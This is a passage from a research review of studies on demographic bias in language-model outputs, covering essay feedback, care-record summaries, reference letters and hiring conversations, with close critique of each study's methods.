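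For GPT-4o mini, the judge picked the reply to the female name as using simpler language in 52.1 percent of pairs and as more "positive and encouraging" in 50.3 percent. With ties counted as half, 50 percent would mean no difference. The second difference is close to what an auditor of praise is looking for, but it amounts to about 503 pairs in 1,000 instead of 500.

Even these small figures may be too large. The judge's choice of the simpler reply matched that of human raters only 58 percent of the time. In one pair of grammar corrections, the judge rated one reply as certainly simpler, while people slightly preferred the other. Eloundou and colleagues therefore call the analysis a proof of concept. They didn't test the judge's ratings for "positive and encouraging" against human raters.

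The study used names, which are a weaker signal than labels. The name belonged to the person asking, so the setup is closer to a student asking ChatGPT about her own essay than to a teacher asking about a pupil's.

### Condescension across accents

A judge can miss real differences as well as report false ones. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) studied three models that take speech as direct input, so a speaker's accent could affect the reply. They used voice cloning to produce the same 40 questions in six English accents, each in a male and a female voice, with and without hesitations. The models gave 2,880 replies. A judge from Google's Gemini family, which was given only the question and the text of the reply, rated each reply from 1 to 5 for condescension, helpfulness, formality and how competent it assumed the user to be.

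Accent had no significant effect on any of the four ratings. When the judge compared replies in pairs for respectfulness, 88 percent of the results were ties. This suggests a uniformly polite tone, but the researchers also recorded a tie whenever reversing the order of the replies changed the judge's answer, so some ties may reflect inconsistent judgments.

Helpfulness was less equal, which an audit of tone alone would have missed. Replies to speakers with Eastern European accents lost 192 paired comparisons and won 142, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). Replies to women with these accents had the lowest average helpfulness rating, 3.15, compared with 3.62 for replies to women with southern British accents.

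The researchers then had 18 people choose the most and least helpful reply from sets of four. These readers rated replies to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly below replies to American ones. The judge did a similar task with six replies at a time, and its ratings showed no significant difference, although replies to Eastern European accents were also near the bottom.

The human readers rated only helpfulness, so the finding that the models were equally respectful comes from the judge alone. Since the judge underestimated the gap in helpfulness, it may have missed a gap in condescension too. The study also used only one voice for each combination of accent and gender, so an apparent effect of accent could be partly due to the particular speaker's voice.

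## Praise in place of criticism in essay feedback

Long before language models wrote feedback, psychologists found that people sometimes give students praise in place of criticism. They use *positive feedback bias* to mean giving minority students more praise and less criticism than white students for equivalent work, and *feedback withholding* to mean leaving out criticism, whether or not extra praise replaces it.

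### Teachers who hold back criticism

Harber (1998), in *Feedback to minorities*, asked white undergraduates to comment on an essay that they believed a Black or a white fellow student had written. They were less critical when they thought the writer was Black. Nishen and Kessels (2021), in *Non-communicated judgements of, versus feedback on, students' essays*, review the experiments that followed. The bias appeared in comments on an essay's content but not in comments on its grammar and other mechanics. Harber attributes the bias to white people's desire to be, or at least look, unprejudiced. Criticism of an argument could look like prejudice because it is partly a matter of opinion, whereas whether a word is misspelled does not depend on who wrote it.

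For *Students' race and teachers' social support affect the positive feedback bias* (2012), Harber and his colleagues gave 113 white middle and high school teachers a deliberately poor essay. The teachers believed their comments would go to a Black, Latino or white student. According to Rutgers' *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?*, they praised the student more and criticized him less when they thought he was Black or Latino than when they thought he was white. Teachers showed this bias toward the supposedly Latino student whether or not they had support from colleagues and administrators, but toward the supposedly Black student only if they lacked that support.

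Nishen and Kessels also describe a 2012 study by Croft and Schmader that counted praise and criticism separately. Evaluators gave minority students about as much praise as they gave white students but less criticism, so an audit for excessive praise alone would have missed the problem.

In their own experiment, Nishen and Kessels had 132 trainee teachers in Germany read weak essays under Turkish and German names. Half wrote feedback to the student, and the other half wrote only for the researchers. Those who wrote to the student were much warmer and made an average of 4.75 suggestions per essay, against 0.31 from the others. Across both groups, trainees made more positive comments about the essay with the Turkish name (4.19 against 3.52), and this gap was no larger when the student would read the comments. A wish to spare the student's feelings therefore can't explain the gap, though the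 trainees may have wanted to look unprejudiced to the researchers.

Language models learn from text written by people with reputations to protect, though the models have none themselves. Mei Tan, who was lead author on *Marked Pedagogies*, told The Hechinger Report that models are "picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". This is plausible, but her study tested only whether the pattern exists, not what causes it.

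### Thirteen prompts for every essay

Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo from OpenAI, and Llama-3.3 70B and Llama-3.1 8B from Meta. They asked each model to pick out passages from an essay and comment on each to help the student revise. Each model did this once with no label and once with each of twelve one-sentence labels. The labels were Black, Hispanic, Asian, white, female, male, English learner, learning disability, above or below academic standards, and motivated or unmotivated. For 600 essays, this produced 31,200 sets of comments.

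The researchers removed very common words and words specific to the essay topics, merged near-synonyms such as "unclear" and "clearer", and then picked the top twenty words for each label by z-score. They read these words in the context of the comments and sorted them into three kinds: what the comment was about, how it judged the writing, and how it addressed the student. They made these decisions together, so there is no measure of how often independent coders would have agreed.

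These are some of the words on their lists:

| Label | Compared with | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | "great", "excellent", "powerful", "stereotype", "our" | "good", "evidence", "claim", "unclear", "grammar" |
| Hispanic | White | "cultural", "family", "English", "vocabulary", "polished" | "evidence", "argument", "reasoning", "error", "proofread" |
| Asian | White | "culture", "respect", "academic", "mindful", "polished" | "evidence", "claim", "vague", "unclear", "confusing" |
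| Female | Male | "love", "wonderful", "empathy", "consider", "may" | "good", "why", "explain", "detail", "data" |
| English learner | No label | "spelling", "tense", "plural", "correct", "mistake" | "argument", "evidence", "reasoning", "strong", "consider" |
| Learning disability | No label | "great", "try", "let's", "easier", "simpler" | "analysis", "reasoning", "compelling", "vague", "consider" |

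GPT-4o told a student labelled Black, "Your personal story is powerful!" GPT-3.5 suggested that another Black student write about "young Black leaders". The models reminded Hispanic students about standard English, and suggested "family responsibilities" to one as a possible example for her argument. GPT-4o advised an Asian student to capitalize "I" in order to "show self-respect and attention to detail". Llama-3.1 wrote to a girl, "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", and GPT-3.5 recommended community service as good for "girls like us". Boys were more likely to get requests for evidence and reasoning.

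Comments on essays by students labeled "English learner" focused on spelling and grammar. Students with a learning disability got encouragement such as "Great start to your argument!", followed by advice to write shorter sentences.

Little of this praise is faint. "Excellent" was more typical of feedback to Black students than to white students, and "good" was less typical. "Commendable" doesn't appear on any of the published lists, though these contain only the top twenty words. The achievement labels produced the closest thing to the contrast between "excellent" and "commendable". Feedback on the same essays used "good" more often when the student was labeled as below academic standards, and "great" and "excellent" more often when the student was labeled as exceeding them.

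Tan and colleagues conclude that students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism. Words such as "unclear" and "vague" became less common for several of these groups, which gives the conclusion some support. But the researchers compared each word's share of the text and did not count criticisms. If a model made the same comments about evidence and then added two sentences about family and culture, "evidence" would make up a smaller share of the feedback.

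### How far the labels shifted the wording

To measure the shifts, Tan and colleagues calculated what they call concentration. For each label, this is the percentage of words in the feedback that belong to the label's top twenty, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic. They then used a regression to estimate how much each label changed this percentage compared with no label, adjusting for the real student's characteristics, the essay's score, the assignment and the model.

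| Label | Share with no label | Change with this label, in points | Change with the opposite or default label, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | +1.87 (180%) | White: +0.35 |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | +2.01 (118%) | White: +0.31 |
| Asian | 2.4% | +1.44 (59%) | White: +0.32 |
| Female | 6.1% | +0.58 (9%) | Male: −0.35 |
| English learner | 4.9% | +3.83 (78%) | none |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | +3.33 (102%) | none |
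| Below standards | 10.6% | +2.37 (22%) | Above standards: −4.25 |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | +4.26 (73%) | Motivated: +0.96 |

The words rose by the largest percentage for Black students, 180 percent, but only from about 1 in every 100 counted words to about 3. The label "English learner" raised their frequency by twice as many words per 100, from about 5 to nearly 9. The effect of "female" was small by either measure.

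The smaller rises with the label "White" are fairly reliable, because the researchers chose those words for being less common in feedback to white students, a choice that would tend to hide any rise.

For the other labels, the way the words were chosen exaggerates the effect. The researchers picked twenty words because they were unusually common in feedback with a certain label, then measured how common they were in that same feedback, so some rise was bound to appear. They also didn't report a correction for testing thousands of words. Choosing the words from half the essays and measuring them in the other half would have given a fairer estimate. A rise as large as 3.83 points is unlikely to be mostly an artefact, but a rise of 0.58 points could be partly one.

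The test with names avoids this problem, because the models wrote new feedback for it. Tan and colleagues replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. Black names still raised the share of words typical of feedback to Black students. Names that were not white or not male slightly raised the share of words typical of feedback to unmotivated students and students with learning disabilities. But the effects were smaller and less consistent than with labels.

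Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, writes that labels can have a larger effect than the quality of the writing. In the regressions, the label effects were often about ten times as large as the effects of the essay's score or the student's real characteristics. This comparison favours the labels, since the measure consists of words chosen because their use varied with the labels. A measure built from the words that best separate strong essays from weak ones might well have given the opposite result.

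More than a tenth of the counted words in the feedback without a label came from the list for low achievers, which includes "should", "error" and "unclear". Tan described that feedback to The Hechinger Report as rather discouraging. It wasn't neutral, so some of the warmth that came with other labels may have been an improvement.

### When a hedge shows respect

The models hedged less with students labelled as low achievers, though one might expect them to hedge more. "Consider" and "might" were typical of feedback to students labelled as exceeding academic standards, while "should", "make sure" and "correct" were typical for those labelled as falling short. GPT-4o told a supposedly weak student to fix the spelling of "looked". Llama-3.3 invited a supposedly strong one to "consider expanding on this thought" and address counterarguments. "Consider" was also less common in feedback to English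 learners, unmotivated students and students with learning disabilities.

Tan and colleagues interpret this phrasing as respect for the student as a writer who can decide what to do with her own essay. An auditor who counted every hedge as a slight would have concluded that the models gave condescending feedback to the best students.

A researcher measuring backhanded praise should check what each hedge weakens. In "Your argument might be convincing", the hedge weakens a compliment, while in "You might add a counterargument" it weakens an instruction, and the student still learns what is missing. A hedged instruction can do harm if the student takes a necessary change for an optional one, but it doesn't imply a low opinion of her.

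Optional phrasing doesn't always signal high expectations, though. "Consider" and "may" were also more typical of feedback to girls than to boys, as were "love" and "wonderful". The comment about "girls like us" began with "Consider". In another comment, GPT-3.5 told a Hispanic student that her cultural background "may shape how you view this discovery", where "may" softens a stereotype.

### Gender and newer models

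Yishan Du, Conrad Borchers and Mutlu Cukurova found the opposite result on optional phrasing and gender in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*. They had six models write feedback on 600 student essays. In one experiment, the prompt said the writer was John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school, or Alex from a mixed school. They turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then tested whether the distance between the groups' replies was larger than with shuffled labels.

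GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B gave different feedback depending on the student's gender. The effect was small in GPT-5 mini and large in Llama. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no significant difference. In the other experiment, the researchers left the student out of the prompt and swapped gendered words inside the essay, such as "cowboys" for "cowgirls". Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models, but the reverse change affected none of them. Du and colleagues call this contrast surprising.

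These distances don't show that any student got worse feedback, and some of them may have a trivial cause. Feedback that greets the student as "Emily", or repeats "cowgirls" from her essay, has a different embedding even if the advice is identical. Du and colleagues argue that their test allows for quoted text because it shuffles feedback from all the essays, but shuffling can't remove the effect of a word that appears under only one label.

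Their evidence on wording is even weaker. They drew 50 samples for each analysis of wording and used GPT-4o mini as the example for stated gender. On a measure of phrasing that leaves the choice to the student, feedback to boys scored 28, feedback to girls 27.1 and feedback to Alex 25.5. They conclude that the model gave boys more autonomy and girls more orders. But the gap between boys and girls is tiny, and girls scored higher than Alex, whose gender the prompt left open. Together with the opposite result in *Marked Pedagogies*, this suggests that nobody yet knows which gender gets more of this phrasing, or whether there is a general pattern.

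The two studies do agree that feedback to girls is more personal. GPT-4o mini used words such as "I" twice as often with girls as with boys (0.16 against 0.08 per 100 words), and its comments to girls included more exclamations.

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) studied tutoring in mathematics, physics and chemistry rather than essay feedback. Five models, including GPT-5-mini, tutored a simulated student, and only the description of the student changed. Another model judged, among other things, whether each correction avoided both discouraging the student and falsely reassuring her, which is close to the question of praise in place of criticism. This quality varied with the student's description for all five tutors in physics and chemistry, but hardly varied in mathematics. First language and immigration made more difference than gender, and the more capable models were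 no fairer than the weakest one.

The published averages ignore direction, so they don't show which students got the false reassurance. They also make small differences look meaningful. Zhao and colleagues treat an effect of 0.10 as the smallest that matters, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every difference favours the same group. GPT-5-mini answered only 150 questions in each science, and by a rough calculation, chance alone would then give an average effect of about 0.075, or more if many of the paired scores were tied. Its average effect for first language in physics, 0.206, is harder to attribute to chance.

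*Marked Pedagogies* left out the newest models, as Sparks noted in June 2026, and the later studies tested nothing newer than GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tan and colleagues expect the problem to persist as models grow and their design improves, because earlier research found biased word associations across generations of models. But the results for Gemini and DeepSeek show that a model may not react measurably to a stated gender, so each new model needs its own test.

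### Should feedback depend on the student?

Good teachers also adapt their comments to the student. A teacher may begin with encouragement because one student is close to giving up, or concentrate on verb tenses because another has just started learning English. Many educators believe that students work harder when teachers acknowledge their culture. The objection is that a model that does the same is teaching well.

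Tan accepts that good teaching often requires adapting feedback to the student, but replies that a teacher knows the student and decides case by case, while a model applies the same pattern to everyone with the same label. *Marked Pedagogies* even suggests that some adaptation may be better than ignoring who students are, provided that developers disclose how the model adapts and can be held accountable for it.

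The reply is stronger for some labels than for others. The label "Black" doesn't indicate what a student needs help with, so it does little to justify giving her evidence less attention. "English learner" does suggest a need, and more comments on grammar may be useful. But comments on her reasoning may disappear, and she needs to learn to argue too. Tan also overstates how uniform the treatment is. The study found average shifts in vocabulary, so many students with a label may have received ordinary feedback.

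Research on human feedback supports encouragement, but not as a substitute for criticism. Park et al. (2024), in *Positive feedback as a lever to boost students' STEM outcomes*, found that positive feedback on calculus exams gave students more confidence in mathematics and a stronger sense of belonging than purely objective feedback did. Both predicted more interest in science subjects and better course grades. The findings were especially strong for minority students.

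Cohen, Steele and Ross tested different ways of giving students criticism. When the criticism came alone, Black students responded less favourably than white students and were more inclined to think the evaluator biased. When the evaluator also invoked high standards and assured the students they could meet them, Black students responded as positively as white students. A model could take this approach with everyone, but it would have to keep the criticism, which may be shrinking, judging by the word lists.

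Praise also needs to depend on the work for students to learn anything from it. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compares feedback from university instructors and language models. The instructors' tone became more positive as grades rose, while the models' tone was positive at every grade level and hardly varied. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) gives an example from statistics exams, in which a model wrote "Good work" about an answer that wasn't correct. It cites the education researchers Hattie and Timperley, who argued that praise "too often deflects attention from the task".

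No student read the feedback in *Marked Pedagogies*, so we don't know whether the shifts in feedback help or harm students. An experiment could give students feedback that a model wrote either for their own label or with no label, then compare the two groups' revised essays and the next essays they write. It would need more than two assignments, since the words linked to race and gender varied with the essay topic.

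In the meantime, teachers can tell the model what a student needs without mentioning the student's group. Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she avoids giving it background about particular students. She gives it her marking rubric and a goal, such as getting a student who usually writes one to three sentences to write four or five. The model can then adapt its comments based on the student's writing, although a name or a turn of phrase in the essay may still suggest a group.

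## Softened wording in care summaries, reference letters and hiring

Soft feedback may leave a student unaware of a fault she could have fixed. In social care, softened summaries of care records may cause older people to miss out on care, because social services help people whose records show that they need it. More than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025).

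### How Gemma summarized care records

Rickman's 617 pairs of care records differed only in gender. Each pair started from a social worker's description of an older person's needs, 200 to 500 words long. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, corrected the spelling and then swapped the gender. Four models summarized both versions: Llama 3 itself, Google's Gemma (2024), Meta's BART (2019) and Google's T5 (2019). Each model summarized every record under six length limits, producing 3,702 summaries for each gender.

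Rickman counted a word as different only if it passed two tests. The first was a chi-squared or Fisher's exact test on the word's total counts, corrected for the number of words tested, and the second was a regression that compared the two versions of each record. Both tests were passed by 34 words for Gemma, 21 for BART, 2 for T5 and none for Llama 3.

These are some of the words that differed in Gemma's summaries:

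| Word | Uses for women | Uses for men |
|---|---|---|
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "ability" | 445 | 306 |
| "require" | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| "able" | 689 | 848 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The largest gap is in how the summaries open. Gemma often began a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs" and a man's with "Mr Smith has care needs". This seemingly trivial difference may matter because a summary has limited space, and an opening about the text may leave less room for details about the woman.

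Gemma used both "able" and "unable" more often for men. It seems to have stated more directly what men could and couldn't do, while it wrote about women's "needs" and how illness affected their "ability". The gaps are modest for any one person. "Unable" appeared 97 more times for men, or about once more in every 38 summaries.

The paired sentences show better than the counts what a reader could lose. In each row, the two records differed only in gender:

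| Gemma's summary of the man | Gemma's summary of the woman |
|---|---|
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | "current situation and her healthcare needs" |
| "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care" |
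| "a disabled individual" | "a wheelchair user" |

The first two rows show softening, since a vague phrase replaces specific illnesses and injuries. The third is closer to a backhanded compliment because, like "commendable, given her background", it praises the woman for doing well despite something, in this case unspecified limitations. The last row isn't softening, because "a wheelchair user" is more informative than "a disabled individual", and many people would prefer it.

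When only the man's summary mentions an illness, the model may have invented it for him or left it out for her. Rickman searched all 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 cases in which a model had used a term that wasn't in the record, 11 for women and 7 for men. Omission therefore explains nearly all the gaps in diagnoses. It may not explain the word "complex", which is a judgement. If the social worker never called the man's history complex, Gemma made his case sound more serious than the record did.

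Judged by tone alone, Gemma would have seemed to favour women. Rickman rejected one sentiment program as sensitive to gender, and the two that remained both rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive, probably because those summaries mentioned illness less. Terms for physical health were about 5 percent more common in the men's summaries, and those for mental health about 8 percent more common. The two programs otherwise agreed little, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.09.

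The older models tended to select different facts for women and men, whereas Gemma more often described the same facts in different words. BART ended one woman's summary by saying she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", and left this out of the man's. "Unwise" appeared 12 times for women and 5 times for men, which is not a significant difference. Rickman points out that even one such sentence could affect how a care worker treats the woman. Statistical tests for patterns across a model's summaries can't show that a particular summary is harmless.

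Llama 3 might have made other changes to the records when it swapped the gender. But those changes would probably have affected every model's summaries, and Llama 3's own summaries showed no significant differences in words or topics. Rickman also tested about 400 invented care notes and again found differences for Gemma but none for Llama 3.

### Why a kinder summary can cost someone care

People want to be described favourably in most evaluations, but in a care assessment, unfavourable facts support a person's case for getting help. A woman who can't wash without help needs that fact in her record. Describing her as "independent" in the summary may please her family but weaken her case.

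Suppose a care manager has ten summaries to read and time for two visits this week. One describes a man of 84 who lives alone with "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". Another describes a woman of 84 who also lives alone as "independent". The manager will probably visit the man first, so the woman will wait longer for the visit that would reveal her needs. Rickman accepts that an in-person assessment should correct some of the first impression, but thinks it optimistic to expect it to correct everything.

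The summary may also stay in the file after the decision, where the next social worker may rely on it and a model may use it to write another summary. Later readers could then miss an illness that the first summary omitted, even though it is still in the original notes.

Nobody has tested how much of this happens. Rickman didn't show the summaries to care managers, and told Local Government Lawyer only that social workers who rely on biased summaries "may assess otherwise identical cases differently". The study used small models, partly because confidential records had to stay on a secure computer with limited memory. Councils may use larger models that behave differently.

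Blunt wording can also do harm. A man described as "unable to meet his needs at home" might end up in residential care when he could have managed at home with some help. Both people need a summary that matches the record, and because the man and the woman have the same record, Gemma's different summaries of them can't both be the best match.

Newer models can underrate a woman's need in another way. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested how urgently Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini thought patients needed care when their symptoms were identical and only their age and gender changed. The models rated women's neurological symptoms as less urgent because they attributed them to a condition more common in women. The gap disappeared at age 65, so this can't explain what Gemma did with records of people who were 82 on average. Gender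 is relevant evidence because it changes the odds of the condition, but a likely diagnosis doesn't rule out a more dangerous one, so a woman may wait longer for care than a man in the same danger.

### Reference letters by the models of 2023 and 2024

Early research on model-written reference letters focused more on which qualities the letters praised than on vague wording. Researchers distinguish *agentic* language, about leading, achieving and acting independently, from *communal* language, about helping and getting on with others. Both are favourable, but the experiments with "Pat" showed that a letter praising only a candidate's warmth can make her seem less competent.

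In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) first had ChatGPT write 120 letters from a few details, such as a name, gender, age and occupation. They divided the odds of several kinds of word in men's letters by the odds in women's. The ratio was 1.18 for agentic words, 0.91 for communal words, 1.08 for words about ability and 1.06 for standout words. They didn't test these ratios for significance because there were so few letters.

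For the main experiment, the researchers gave the models Wikipedia biographies with the names and genders changed, so that a man and a woman had the same career. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca, a small open model, wrote 4,228. Programs classified each sentence as formal or informal, positive or negative, and agentic or communal. Both models' letters for men had a significantly higher share of agentic sentences than their letters for women. ChatGPT's letters for men were also more positive, and Alpaca's were more formal.

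The agency gap in ChatGPT's letters had a t-value of 10.47, which is very strong evidence that the gap exists but doesn't show that it is large. If the letters were split evenly between genders, the gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Wan and Chang (2024) later found in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* that the program used to measure agency classified only 66 percent of their test sentences correctly.

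The lists of individual words are weaker evidence. Wan and colleagues ranked words by their raw odds ratios, which favour rare words. Alpaca's top ten adjectives for men included "orange", and ChatGPT's for women included "weekly". ChatGPT's list for women did contain "warm" and "emotional", but its list for men contained "kind", "humble" and "generous", which fits the stereotype poorly.

Wan and colleagues also concluded that models exaggerate gender bias when they invent details. They used another program to find sentences that the biography didn't support, then compared those sentences with the whole letter. For men, they tested only whether the invented sentences were more formal, positive or agentic, and for women, only whether they were less so. In all six comparisons, one gender's result was significant and the other's p-value was 0.99 or 1.00. In a one-sided test, a p-value that close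 to 1 means the difference ran strongly in the opposite direction from the one tested, so the invented sentences differed from the whole letter in the same direction for both genders. For example, ChatGPT's were less agentic for both men and women. These tests don't show that invention widened the gender gap.

In one of the sample letters, ChatGPT praised Kelly's "exceptional academic performance" and then wrote that her ability to communicate her ideas "is commendable". In that context, "commendable" is ordinary praise. In the sample from Joseph's letter, ChatGPT called him "a natural leader" but didn't mention how well he communicates, so we can't tell from the two samples whether he would have got a stronger adjective.

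Wan and Chang extended the work to race and to two other kinds of text. They wrote 5,400 prompts for biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters, naming people of two genders and four racial groups, and ran them through ChatGPT, Mistral 7B and Llama 3. A new classifier correctly labeled 92 percent of its test sentences as agentic or communal. But ChatGPT had written those sentences to be clearly one or the other, so they were probably easier to classify than sentences from ordinary letters.

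For each text, Wan and Chang subtracted the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. They then calculated how much the result varied between groups. A variance of 0 would mean that every group got the same balance. These are the averages over comparisons by gender, by race and by both together:

| Kind of text | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 50.7 | 50.6 | 37.1 |
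| Reviews of professors | 24.6 | 49.4 | 92.9 |
| Reference letters | 27.9 | 37.5 | 40.4 |
| Average | 34.4 | 45.8 | 56.8 |

The square roots of the three averages are about 6, 7 and 7.5, which is roughly the typical spread between groups in percentage points. Texts about men were generally more agentic than texts about women, and texts about white people were often more agentic than texts about other groups. In reviews by ChatGPT and Llama 3, Black women had the least agentic descriptions. Some of the variance must be due to chance. The reviews used only about 75 prompts for each combination of race and gender, so even an unbiased model would have scored above 0.

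Telling the models to be fair didn't reliably help. Wan and Chang added an instruction to show no bias in language agency by gender or race. The overall variance fell in four of the nine combinations of model and text and rose in the other five. In ChatGPT's reference letters, the variance between genders fell from 43.6 to 3.2, but the variance between races rose from 8.0 to 51.4. In its reviews of white professors, a gap of 6 points in favour of men became a gap of 17 points in favour of women, which a check only for bias in favour of men might have missed.

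Other studies from this period found similar patterns. Huang (2024), in *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write student evaluations of "Mary Woods" and "John Woods" in six university subjects. The model used more words about being approachable and supportive for Mary, and more about being entertaining for John. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, describes a study in which GPT-3.5 used more agentic terms in letters for men. All these models are now several generations old, so the results may not describe current ones.

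### Repeating the letter test on newer models

The closest repeat found almost none of the old pattern. For *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, the researchers used ChatGPT-5.0 in October 2025. They wrote 30 pairs of prompts about applicants for training in orthopaedic surgery, each with the same details for "Hannah" and "Eric". A word-counting program then measured what percentage of each letter belonged to various categories:

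| Kind of word | Eric | Hannah | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 2.15% | 2.11% | 0.76 |
| Communal | 0.88% | 0.86% | 0.86 |
| Tentative, such as "may" | 0.93% | 0.87% | 0.66 |
| Moral, such as "commendable" | 0.36% | 0.30% | 0.24 |

The last row is the closest these studies come to testing for "commendable". If anything, Eric's letters used more words of that kind. But the category also includes "dignified" and "greedy", so the percentage doesn't show how often ChatGPT wrote "commendable" for either applicant.

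Hannah's letters did have more auxiliary verbs, personal pronouns and words about communication. But the researchers made 30 comparisons, excluding the obviously gendered words, and one or two would be expected to be significant by chance. None of the three differences appeared when they repeated the experiment with the name "Alex" and changed only the pronouns. Instead, the letters for women had more words about helping others (p = 0.003). None of these results would remain significant after correction for 30 tests.

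With 30 pairs, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The agency gap in ChatGPT's letters from 2023 was roughly half that size, so the newer model could have a similar gap that the study did not detect. The program also counted words without analyzing sentences, so it would have missed most faint praise.

The 2026 evidence comes from related tasks. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by several model families and found no broad difference between women and men in agentic or communal words. This may be partly because résumés leave less room for opinion than letters do.

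A gap in agentic language can still matter when a model reads an application. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models scored candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs advertised in agentic or communal language. Women averaged 6.72 for the agentic advertisements, slightly below men's 6.85, and 7.53 for the communal ones, above men's 7.11. The change in men's scores was smaller and not significant. The experiment changed the wording of advertisements, not references, but it suggests that models associate women with communal jobs even when they don't score women lower overall.

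### Admiring a candidate for the wrong reason

Strong praise can also take the place of an assessment. For *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write conversations in which two hiring managers discuss a candidate. Every candidate was 35 and had five years' experience as either a schoolteacher or a software developer. The prompts varied whether the candidate was blind, was autistic or had cerebral palsy, and many also gave a gender, nationality or caste. There were 47 profiles and 2,820 conversations.

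The researchers looked for eight kinds of harm. The closest to backhanded praise is what disability scholars call *inspiration porn*, which means presenting people as admirable mainly because of their marginalized identity or the hardship that goes with it. In one example, GPT-4.1 wrote that a candidate's "background could be inspiring for students", a warm remark that gives no information about whether he can teach.

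"Commendable" can express this kind of admiration, though it usually doesn't. Consider two invented comments about a blind teacher:

> Her lessons are commendably clear.

> It is commendable that she teaches at all.

The first praises her work and would make sense about any teacher, but the second makes sense only if the writer thinks a blind person normally couldn't teach. An auditor who looked only for weak adjectives would miss this difference, which lies in the reason for the admiration.

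The researchers also don't object to every mention of hardship. If a candidate writes in her application that she built her own software for reading code aloud, a manager can fairly admire that as evidence of skill. The prompt in these conversations gave no such evidence, but GPT-4.1 still wrote that a disabled candidate's resilience "translates into persistence and problem-solving skills", an inference based only on his identity.

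This sort of admiration appeared in 30 percent of Llama 3.1's conversations and 65 percent of GPT-4.1's, with the other four models in between. But doubts about disabled candidates' competence or independence appeared in 85 percent of Llama 3.1's conversations, compared with 59 percent of GPT-4.1's and 34 percent of Claude 3.7's, so a low rate of admiration didn't mean that a model treated disabled candidates well. Admiration was more common for teachers than for developers. It was also about 50 percent more common when a disabled candidate was Dalit (a caste group that has long faced severe discrimination in India) and either a woman or transgender.

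Phutane and colleagues emphasize that at least one of the eight harms appeared in 99.7 percent of conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3 percent of those about a candidate without a disability. The second figure is so high because the prompt listed the candidate's disability as "none", and some models produced remarks that this would save money on adjustments. Several harms, such as admiring someone for a disability, can hardly occur when the candidate doesn't have one, so a large gap was almost certain. The differences between models and between groups of disabled candidates are more informative.

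The setup probably raised the rates as well. The prompt gave the managers little to discuss except the candidate's identity, and the researchers noticed that models tended to comment on every line of the profile. The rates might be much lower with a full application that includes a work history. The models were also writing fictional dialogue, and they might be more careful if asked for a written assessment.

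GPT-5 labelled most of the conversations. On a sample, its labels agreed well with the researchers' labels, but the researchers had found the categories hard to apply themselves. Their agreement with one another was only 0.37 in the first round, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.71 after two rounds of discussion. Four widely used programs for detecting toxic language flagged none of the conversations.

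### How far the results depend on the model

The changes in wording were different in each setting, and so were their likely costs:

| Study | What changed | Who was affected | Variation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickman | Descriptions of need became vaguer or disappeared | Women | Clear in Gemma, none found in Llama 3 |
| Wan and colleagues | Letters contained less about leading and achieving | Women | Present in both models |
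| Wan and Chang | Texts contained less about leading and achieving | Women and racial minorities, especially Black women | Present in all three, but their order changed with the task |
| Phutane and colleagues | Admiration or doubt took the place of qualifications | Disabled candidates | Admiration in 30 to 65 percent of conversations |

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in care summaries, but it had the highest average bias in the study by Wan and Chang. Both studies used the version with 8 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the contrast, but the difference in tasks probably does. A care record provides the content for a summary, while a prompt for a review of a professor gives little more than a name, gender, race and department, so the model has to invent the rest and may fall back on stereotypes. The studies also measured different things, so Llama 3's care summaries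 could contain a difference in agency that Rickman's word counts missed.

Two models doing the same task can show opposite gender differences in their wording. Gemma used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, while BART used forms of "disable" 18 times for women and never for men. An auditor who tested only one model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

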